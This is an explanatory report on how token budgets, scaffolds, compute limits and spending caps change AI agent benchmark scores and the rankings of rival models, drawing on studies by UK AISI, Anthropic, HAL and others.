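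The curve can never fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier correct one. Models therefore get credit for a correct answer even if they can't identify which of their answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

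The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level, with the spread:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
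| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

For comparisons between models, the spread of the gains matters more than their average, because equal gains leave the gaps between models unchanged. On the first two benchmarks, the spread is almost as large as the average, so a larger budget must have changed some gaps considerably. FrontierMath is weak evidence, though, because the test used only 12 problems and the average gain was less than one and a half problems.

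Budgets matter more on the two programming benchmarks than the small gains in the table suggest, because where the usual budget is a range, the table measures from its upper end. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the Institute's work on budgets, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement must lie within the range that published tests use. Two testers could therefore both use a normal budget for TerminalBench and still get very different scores for the same model.

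Readers often can't check for this. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources for scores on these benchmarks and UK AISI's hacking tests. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no limit on turns.

### Where the two developers' models level off

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if its final slope is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens but had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000.

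The developers' models differed most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam. When models received feedback, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were still improving at 5 million tokens, while all three GPT models and Opus 4.5 had levelled off. Without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving at 30 million tokens with or without feedback. Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it.

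A larger budget would therefore probably help some Anthropic models on Humanity's Last Exam and some OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro. The effect may be small, since a curve counts as still improving even if ten times the budget would add only one or two points. McFadyen and colleagues expect the two GPT curves on SWE-Bench Pro to flatten soon after 30 million tokens.

On FrontierMath, the oldest model from each company, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally continued to improve.

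McFadyen and colleagues do not report whether any model overtook a rival as the budget grew. On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models clearly tended to score higher at the largest budget, and on all the benchmarks they tended to begin succeeding with fewer tokens. This pattern makes some kinds of overtaking less likely, because a newer model's curve that starts earlier and ends higher moves away from the older model's curve instead of crossing it. But the tendency to start earlier was fairly weak, and it is little help in predicting how rivals released within a few weeks of each other, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, compare.

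### Several answers, or several attempts

A tester also has to decide how many answers a model may submit. Allowing multiple answers raised scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the scaffold showed models whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it didn't.

Feedback suits tasks where a real user could also check the result, for example by running a program. For an expert question where the user has no answer key, the score without feedback better reflects normal use.

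The scaffold ended an attempt if another model judged that at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing. On FrontierMath without feedback, 94% of attempts ended this way and 6% used up their tokens. Some curves may therefore have levelled off because the scaffold stopped models that kept repeating an answer. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have achieved more with the same budget.

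A tester can also divide the budget among several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten shorter attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored lower with ten short attempts than with one long one.

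On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into many short attempts. Splitting it will therefore tend to make older models look closer to newer ones than spending the same total on one long attempt would.

### Compaction and reasoning effort

Long budgets are useful only if the scaffold can keep a run going after the context window fills up. McFadyen and colleagues set their compaction threshold at 130,000 tokens because that was about 65% of the smallest window among their models, 200,000 tokens. They used the same threshold for every model, so models with larger windows couldn't use the extra space. Each model also wrote its own summaries during compaction, which gave an advantage to models that are good at deciding what to keep.

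Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, used a different rule in a test of security agents. Their scaffold compacted the history when it filled 90% of each model's context window, using the developer's own compaction method where available. This is closer to equal opportunity, but differences in scores could then come from the compaction methods.

Reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it acts, is just as hard to equalise. McFadyen and colleagues set it to "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, with at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call. Each company defines its own settings, so the same name wouldn't guarantee the same amount of thinking. Using each model's default doesn't solve the problem either. Claude Opus 4.8 uses high effort by default, so Kassianik and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 at high effort for a closer comparison.

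The effort setting made little difference to the score in that case. GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% on a set of defensive security investigations at its standard setting and 81.4% at high effort, which cost 14% more. But GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled in the standard scaffold when ARC Prize raised the effort from low to maximum. Higher effort could even lower a score under a tight token budget, because the model would have fewer tokens left for acting.

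### Hacking tests with up to 100 million tokens

UK AISI's evidence on large budgets is strongest for hacking. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes UK AISI's joint work with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation tested models released in or before November 2025 on its own private tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

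Success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens would therefore add about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but would use 25 times as many extra tokens. An average attempt at UK AISI's limit still cost only around $10, and none cost more than $60. The total cost is high because a reliable result needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

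Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older models did. UK AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. All the models used the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the difference in gains comes at least partly from the models. But the experiment varied only the budget, so it can't show whether an older model would have gained as much as the newer ones in a scaffold that suited it better.

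A small token budget mainly makes agents fail long tasks that they could complete with a larger one. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, UK AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose with the time a skilled person would take. The fitted relationship implies that a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The longest tasks, which a cap cuts off first, are often the ones that separate the best models.

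The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

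The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. UK AISI's earlier post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that the longest task in this set took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour time horizon would be an extrapolation beyond the tasks. The post also states that success rates without the smaller cap were too high to calculate any time horizon.

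UK AISI keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold both lead it to underestimate what models can do. The cap can also affect comparisons between rival developers' models. With the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved only five of them every time. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt, so Anthropic's lead on these tasks was due entirely to the cap.

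UK AISI also uses longer tests, which simulate attacks on whole networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the attack in three of its ten attempts.

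Not all models had ten attempts at the full budget. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, for example, had five. Having fewer attempts only makes a model's average number of steps less precise, but it lowers the chance that the model ever finishes. A model with a 30% chance of finishing on each attempt has a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts and an 83% chance in five.

### UK AISI's evidence on scaffolds

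These experiments hold the scaffold fixed. Among UK AISI's publications, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes closest to comparing scaffolds. It plots two trends on the original SWE-bench, one for the strongest model of the time in a simple ReAct scaffold and one for the strongest agent with the best scaffold built by outsiders. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised average success by almost 40%. It had narrowed by the latest tests, though UK AISI could not tell whether scaffolds mattered less or the benchmark was becoming too easy.

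This is good evidence that a plain scaffold can understate what the best agents can do. But each trend includes only the leader at a given time, so it doesn't show whether a better scaffold would help Anthropic's models more than OpenAI's. To find out, evaluators would have to run rival models in several scaffolds at several budgets.

UK AISI has also used coding-agent scaffolds and a purpose-built Inspect test to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. In this case study, which was not a controlled comparison, the methods that took more human work gave more conclusive results.

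### Tokens, dollars, turns and hours

Each kind of limit makes something different equal, so changing the unit can help one model and hurt another:

| Limit | Equal for every model | Models it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Number of word fragments | Concise models, whatever their price |
| Dollars | Amount spent | Models with cheap tokens |
| Turns | Number of actions | Models that do a lot in each action |
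| Hours | Time on the clock | Models that run on fast servers |

Kassianik and colleagues used a spending limit. They gave models up to $2.10 for each attempt at Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and then calculated what each would have scored with a limit of $0.80:

| Model | Limit of $0.80 | Full run | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
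| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |

The larger budget cut GPT-5.5's lead over Opus from 36 points to 20 but did not change the order of the three models. GPT-5.5 had little to gain because it had already solved nearly everything for less than $0.80. The agents did not know about the spending limit, so the lower scores show the effect of cutting a run short, not how well a model can economise.

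A limit on turns might well have changed the ranking. DeepSeek averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 24 for Opus. Most models solved nearly all the puzzles they would ever solve within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek was still solving new ones after 800. DeepSeek's tokens are so much cheaper that its whole test still cost about half as much as Opus's. A dollar limit therefore leaves room for its many calls, while a limit of 50 calls would cut off many of DeepSeek's successes and few of Opus's.

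Raising the spending limit helped much less in the defensive investigations, where agents searched security logs to find out how an attack had happened. Doubling DeepSeek's limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Opus scored highest on these tasks and made fewer tool calls than either GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek. So a budget that is too small for one kind of task may be ample for another, even in the same scaffold.

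Turns are also a poor substitute for tokens. To compare published tests, McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens their models used before reaching common turn limits on SWE-Bench Pro. Fifty turns used about 473,000 tokens, and 250 turns used about 16 million. Five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens, probably because the model rereads its growing history at each turn.

How much a model can do within a time limit depends on equipment that the tester may not control. TerminalBench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, depending on the task. If a company's servers respond slowly, its model will complete fewer steps in that time. McFadyen and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by rerunning any attempt in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes.

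Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, that success costs $20. If raising the limit to $5 per attempt produces five successes, the ten attempts cost at most $50, or at most $10 per success. Raising the limit further eventually makes successes more expensive, because most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. This method helps a tester avoid waste, but the budget with the lowest cost per success may differ between models, and a well-funded attacker might be willing to spend far more.

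### Memory and computing power

In agent tests, the computer the model works on also has limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 six times with the same Claude model and scaffold, changing only the available memory and computing power. At the strictest setting, the system ended any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended amount for that task, even for a moment. The score was 6 points higher with no limit.

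Giving the agents up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. System failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while system failures fell by only 1.6. The agents could now try methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

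A memory limit could affect rival models differently. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a standard set of data-science tools, and when memory was low the attempt crashed before they had written any code. Others wrote the necessary mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. A tight limit favours writing the mathematics from scratch, while a generous one lets both approaches succeed.

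Anthropic found the same pattern in several Claude models, though its size varied. The pattern seemed to hold for other companies' models, but Anthropic did not test them rigorously. The experiment therefore shows that a score can move by 6 points, but not how much the gap between rival models would change. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

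Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the testers document and match their computer settings. It has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API slows down when many people are using it, though it has not measured this. Outside testers can't easily reserve hardware for their tests as a developer can, so their score for a company's model may depend partly on how busy the company's servers are.

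## How often a change of scaffold changes the order of models

Unlike a memory limit, a scaffold combines dozens of settings. Testing whether a change of scaffold changes the order of models requires a crossed experiment, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. METR's preliminary pairings had this design, but they covered only two models and came without scores. Other teams have run larger crossed experiments or assembled them from public leaderboard results.

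### Which parts of a score can change the ranking

The result of a run depends on the model, the scaffold and the task, and on how well these suit each other. Statisticians write this as a sum:

score = average + model + scaffold + task + model×scaffold + model×task + scaffold×task + remainder

The model term is how far a model's average score over all scaffolds and tasks is above or below the average for all models. The model×scaffold term is how much better or worse a model does with a particular scaffold than you would expect from the separate model and scaffold terms. The remainder includes luck.

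Suppose models A and B run in the same scaffold on the same tasks. The average, scaffold, task and scaffold×task terms are then the same for both, so they cancel when a tester subtracts B's score from A's:

A − B = difference in model + difference in model×scaffold + difference in model×task + difference in remainder

A scaffold can therefore halve every score without changing the order. The model×task term and the remainder can distort the order, but they shrink as the tester adds tasks, because tasks that suit A balance out tasks that suit B. The model×scaffold term doesn't shrink, because a scaffold that suits A keeps helping A as tasks are added.

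Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, turn this into a measure of reliability, using a method that psychologists developed for exams and ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation in models' measured scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With V for variance, n for the number of scaffolds and t for the number of tasks:

reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model×scaffold)/n + V(model×task)/t + V(remainder)/(n × t)]

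With unlimited tasks, the last two terms vanish:

reliability → V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(interaction)/n]

If the model variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 0.5, the reliability of a test with one scaffold can't exceed 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks it has. With three scaffolds, the limit is 0.86.

The same arithmetic can help a tester decide how to split a fixed number of runs between tasks and scaffolds. Suppose the model×task variance is 1, the remainder is 3.3 and the tester has 150 runs per model. Running 150 tasks in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.65, while running 50 tasks in each of three scaffolds gives 0.83.

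Reliability doesn't directly show how many pairs of models would swap places. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r between two scaffolds, the expected share (with the angle in radians) is:

share of pairs that swap = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

In the example with unlimited tasks, r is 0.67 and 27% of pairs swap order. That figure is an average over all pairs, so models with similar scores swap more often and models with very different scores hardly ever do.

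Reliability also depends on which models the tester includes. If the tester drops the weak models and the model variance falls from 1 to 0.25, reliability with one scaffold falls from 0.67 to 0.33, even though the scaffold hasn't changed.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues applied this method to the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues described in 2025. The data consist of 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, where the same model at two reasoning settings counts as two models. The results differ greatly between benchmarks:

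| Measure | What it asks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reliability | Does the benchmark rank whole agents consistently? | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Model reliability | Does it rank the models themselves consistently? | 0.148 | 0.841 |
| Inter-scaffold reliability | Do two scaffolds rank the models alike? | 0.151 | 0.852 |

System reliability is high because it counts a good fit between model and scaffold as part of what the test should measure. Someone choosing between finished agents can trust these rankings far more than someone who wants to know which model is better.

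Inter-scaffold reliability is a correlation, so the formula above gives a rough share of model pairs that would swap order if the scaffold changed. The share is about 45% on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, and about 18% on CORE-Bench Hard. It would be 50% if the two rankings were unrelated. Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for reliability is 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web, which corresponds to 30% to 50% of pairs, and 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard, which corresponds to 10% to 28%.

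The order of models can change even in the best case. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from first to last of four Claude models when run with Claude Code.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that even unlimited tasks would raise model reliability by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

They also analysed all the benchmarks together. Their central estimates imply a model variance of about 0.88 on a given benchmark and an interaction variance of about 0.43, a ratio close to the one in the worked example. If these estimates are right, changing the scaffold would reverse the order of about a quarter of model pairs on a typical benchmark.

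The data are sparse. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so the estimate of the interaction between model and scaffold depends almost entirely on statistical assumptions. Most benchmarks also pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. Two general-purpose scaffolds might produce the same order of models more often.

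### A loss of 34 points with no change of order

HAL also provides a striking example of a stable order. SWE-bench Verified Mini is a set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which HAL ran in SWE-agent and in its own general-purpose scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite these scores:

| Model | SWE-agent | HAL's general-purpose scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | −34 |
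| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 46% | 12% | −34 |

Each model solved 17 fewer tasks in one scaffold than in the other, and Sonnet led GPT-5 by 22 points in both. A reader who compared Sonnet's 34% in the lower-scoring scaffold with GPT-5's 46% in the other would conclude that GPT-5 was better. Using either scaffold for both models would have given the right order.

Whether there was an interaction depends on the scale. Both models lost the same number of percentage points, so there was no interaction on that scale. But Sonnet kept half its score and GPT-5 only about a quarter, and GPT-5 lost more in log-odds, the scale on which Hardy and colleagues measure variance. A reversal of order shows up on either scale, which is a good reason to count reversals as well as estimate variances.

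A third model, OpenAI's o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, so it must have scored at least that much in SWE-agent, slightly more than GPT-5. Unless it scored about 60% or higher there, it finished below GPT-5's 12% in the other scaffold. The change of scaffold therefore probably reversed the order of o4-mini and GPT-5, although it preserved the order of the first two models.

### Starace's rankings on GAIA

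Unlike HAL, Starace tested each of his five models in all three scaffolds. He also published his hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

To test for an interaction, he fitted one statistical model that assumed each scaffold helped every AI model equally and another that let a scaffold's effect vary between AI models. The second fitted the data far better than chance would explain, with or without the runs spoiled by a software defect.

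The ranking on GAIA's harder questions depends on how one treats those runs. The defect affected only Claude models, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. The table leaves the spoiled runs out and gives the score with them counted as failures in brackets:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
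| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% (70%) | 82% (66%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% (62%) | 71% (60%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% (43%) | 24% (22%) |

If the spoiled runs are excluded, Opus is 21 points behind GPT-5.5 in ReAct but 6 points ahead in the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater. If they are counted as failures, Opus is third in every scaffold.

The defect tended to occur when context compaction had removed web addresses that the model had used earlier, so the spoiled runs were probably long ones on difficult questions. Leaving them out therefore inflates Claude's score, but counting them as failures penalizes Claude for a fault in the software around it.

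Without the spoiled runs, the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct by 28 points for Opus, 22 for Sonnet and 19 for Haiku. Gemini gained only 6 points and GPT-5.5 only 2, and either gain could be due to chance. Starace concludes that the developer mattered more than how capable the model was. The experiment included only one model each from Google and OpenAI, so it can't show whether this holds for their other models.

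Part of Claude's gain may come from ReAct's different tools, but tools don't explain all of the interaction between model and scaffold. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools, yet moving from the rater design to the planner-then-executor design raised Gemini's score by 11 points and GPT-5.5's by 4, barely changed Opus's, and lowered Haiku's by 26.

Gemini also overtook GPT-5.5, and the defect affected neither model. But the comparison used 86 questions, and GPT-5.5 led by 3 points in one scaffold and trailed by 4 in the other, so this reversal could be luck. All these results come from models with their reasoning mode off, while most testers now run them with it on.

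In Starace's published scores, changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in 10 of 60 comparisons when the spoiled runs are excluded, and in 8 when they are counted as failures. Each comparison covers one pair of the five models, at one of two levels of difficulty, on two of the three scaffolds. At most 40 of the comparisons could have been reversals, because at least two of the three scaffolds must agree on the order of any pair.

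Haiku always ranked last, so none of the reversals involved it. Among the strongest models from the three companies, the order could have reversed in at most 12 of the 18 comparisons. It reversed in 10 with the spoiled runs excluded and in 6 with them included.

### Three models chosen for being close

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own experiment with GPT-5.4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which they chose because the three were close together on a public coding leaderboard. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each of three scaffolds.

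The minimal scaffold had no compression of earlier work and no retries. The improved one added both, with simpler tool descriptions. The full one also checked the model's work at each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Average scores were:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
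| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model came first in each scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, the most possible with three models and three scaffolds.

The six reversals are weaker evidence than they seem, because six would occur 47% of the time if the three models were equally good and their order in each scaffold were due to chance alone. The largest gap between two models in the same scaffold is only 5 points, or five tasks.

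Luck could also account for the whole interaction. If each model had a 50% chance of solving each task in a third of the set, the average of two runs would typically be off by about 2 points, enough to produce about as much apparent interaction as the table contains. The experiment shows that a tester can't reliably order these three models with 100 tasks, but it doesn't show that different scaffolds favour different models.

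### Public submissions to SWE-bench

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used results that developers had already submitted to the SWE-bench leaderboard. Only 61 of the 134 submissions on SWE-bench Verified named a single identifiable model. These 61 covered 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations of 30 models and 34 scaffolds.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a range of 29.8 percentage points. For models tested in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. For scaffolds tested with at least two models, the median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points.

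Liu and colleagues then tried to explain the scores by adding a number for each model to a number for each scaffold, with no interaction. This explained 98.9% of the variation among 20 connected combinations of 7 models and 10 scaffolds. A close fit was almost guaranteed, because the calculation had 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 scores, so the result is weak evidence that interactions hardly matter.

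A more direct test compared pairs of models that had both run in the same two scaffolds. There were nine such sets of four results, and six showed a significant interaction between model and scaffold after correction for running nine tests. In two cases, the scaffold that was better with one model was worse with the other. One of these compared Agentless with a scaffold from the software company EPAM, and the better scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the worse one for GPT-4o.

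That reverses the order of the scaffolds, which doesn't mean the order of the models reverses too. Suppose model A scores 60 in scaffold 1 and 55 in scaffold 2, while model B scores 30 and 35. Each model has a different best scaffold, but A scores far higher than B in both. The finding matters to someone choosing a scaffold for a particular model. It also means a tester can't correct a leaderboard by subtracting a fixed number of points for each scaffold.

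EPAM's scaffold also changed over time. Its three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, a spread of 116. The three interactions that Liu and colleagues describe in detail all involve this scaffold, and the largest is 83 tasks. Some of the apparent interaction may therefore come from comparing different versions of EPAM's software.

The leaderboard can't establish the order of neighboring submissions at the top, where the models people most want to compare are. Liu and colleagues compared the 29 adjacent pairs among the top 30 submissions, task by task, and found no significant difference in any of them. If two neighbors swapped places in another scaffold, the swap would mean very little.

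### Smaller tests and findings of stable order

In two smaller experiments, the order of models stayed the same or nearly so. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a test of command-line work, in three open-source scaffolds:

| Model | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 50% | 50% |
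| MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen's lead in points | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Qwen led in all three. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks for some combinations, but Qwen also leads by that count. Each score has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the result is consistent with a stable order but doesn't prove it.

Each scaffold tended to fail in the same ways with both models, which is consistent with a scaffold main effect and may explain why the models responded so similarly. Goose mostly stopped without a solution when it got stuck, OpenHands more often submitted wrong answers or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. However, MiniMax hit the 40-turn limit in Goose on eight tasks and Qwen on only one, which may be why the gap between the models was widest in Goose.

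The scaffold affected token use far more than it affected scores. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though the scaffolds counted tokens slightly differently. A tight token budget could therefore have produced much larger differences in score.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, used the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, the customer-service test. Each model had one attempt at the same 15 tasks. These are the numbers solved:

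| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot (with worked examples) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act (no written reasoning) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o solved four fewer tasks with ReAct than with tool calling, a drop of 27 points. Sonnet never solved fewer tasks than Haiku or GPT-4o. Haiku and GPT-4o swapped places, but they were never more than one task apart. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run unchanged, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. A swap based on one task is therefore well within the noise, and the researchers present their results as estimates rather than as a test.

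*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) is the largest study to report a stable order. It covers 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. According to Starace's summary, predictions of absolute scores became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but the rank order remained stable.

This is compatible with the low model reliability on HAL. Ndzomga wanted to make testing cheaper by predicting how agents would rank, and an agent includes its scaffold. Hardy and colleagues also found that agent rankings were very consistent. And a long ranking that mixes strong and weak agents can stay almost the same while the top two models swap places.

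The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Largest score change for one model | Change in the order of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues, HAL | 54 | 13, with 2 or 3 per benchmark | Not reported | Roughly 18% to 45% of pairs, depending on the benchmark |
| HAL, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 3 | 2 | Nearly 48 points | None between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, probably one between GPT-5 and o4-mini |
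| Starace | 5 | 3 | 28 points | 8 or 10 of 60 comparisons |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 13 points | 6 of 9 comparisons, all between close models |
| Liu and colleagues | 30 | 34, mostly not crossed | 30 points | Not tested |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 8 points | None in 3 comparisons |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 27 points | 2 of 18 comparisons, by one task |
| Ndzomga | Over 70 configurations | 33 | Not reported | Stable, for agents |

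Whether two models change order depends more on the gap between their scores than on how much each score changes. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 lost 34 points each and kept their order, while GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 swapped places although neither moved by more than 9 points. The clearest evidence of a large reversal between rivals comes from Starace's experiment, where Opus 4.7 overtook GPT-5.5, but that result depends on leaving out the spoiled runs.

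### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in their "Binding Constraint Thesis" that on long tasks, when models are of similar strength, the choice of scaffold often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model.

They reason that a model has only the information the scaffold gives it. The scaffold determines what stays in the context, how quickly the model receives information about an error, and whether it can return to an earlier state. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but they think it can't make up for a scaffold that gives it no chance to detect and correct the ones it makes.

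To test the thesis, they calculate the variance of each model's score across scaffolds and average it over the models. They then calculate the variance of scores across models within each scaffold and average it over the scaffolds. In their own experiment, the first average is 7.8 times the second. They say the thesis would be false if a crossed experiment with comparable models on long tasks found more variance between models than between scaffolds.

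The same calculation on the other crossed experiments gives very different answers:

| Experiment | Variance between scaffolds ÷ variance between models |
|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, three close models | 7.8 |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, tau-bench | 2.7 |
| Starace, harder questions, strongest model from each company, spoiled runs left out | 2.5 |
| The same, spoiled runs counted as failures | 0.5 |
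| Starace, harder questions, all five models, spoiled runs left out | 0.3 |
| Vats and Golev | 0.7 |

A ratio above 1 supports the thesis. In Starace's data, adding two weaker Claude models lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 0.3, so the ratio depends as much on the choice of models as on the scaffolds. The thesis accounts for this because it covers only comparable models. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues also built their scaffolds to differ, and one scaffold could not even retry after an error. A high ratio is likely when the models are close and the scaffolds are very different. Vats and Golev's ratio of 0.7 comes from two fairly similar models in three scaffolds that programmers actually use, and it would count against the thesis if the experiment were larger.

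Zhang, Xu and colleagues also cite SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in Scale AI's common scaffold. They contrast this spread with the 9.5 points Opus 4.5 gained in Claude Code. With Augment's lower score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, however, the gain is only 3.9 points, which is less than the spread between models.

Their other example from that benchmark is Morph's search tool, which they say reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5. They also report that the tool raised every model's score by 2.1 to 2.2 points. Gains this similar can reverse the order only if the two models were almost tied without the tool or if only one of them had it.

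The pooled HAL data cover many more models and scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues found it about equally likely that scaffolds vary more than models or less. On SWE-bench, Liu and colleagues estimated that the range of scaffold effects was 0.78 times the range of model effects. These results support the claim that scaffolds often matter about as much as models, but not that they usually matter more.

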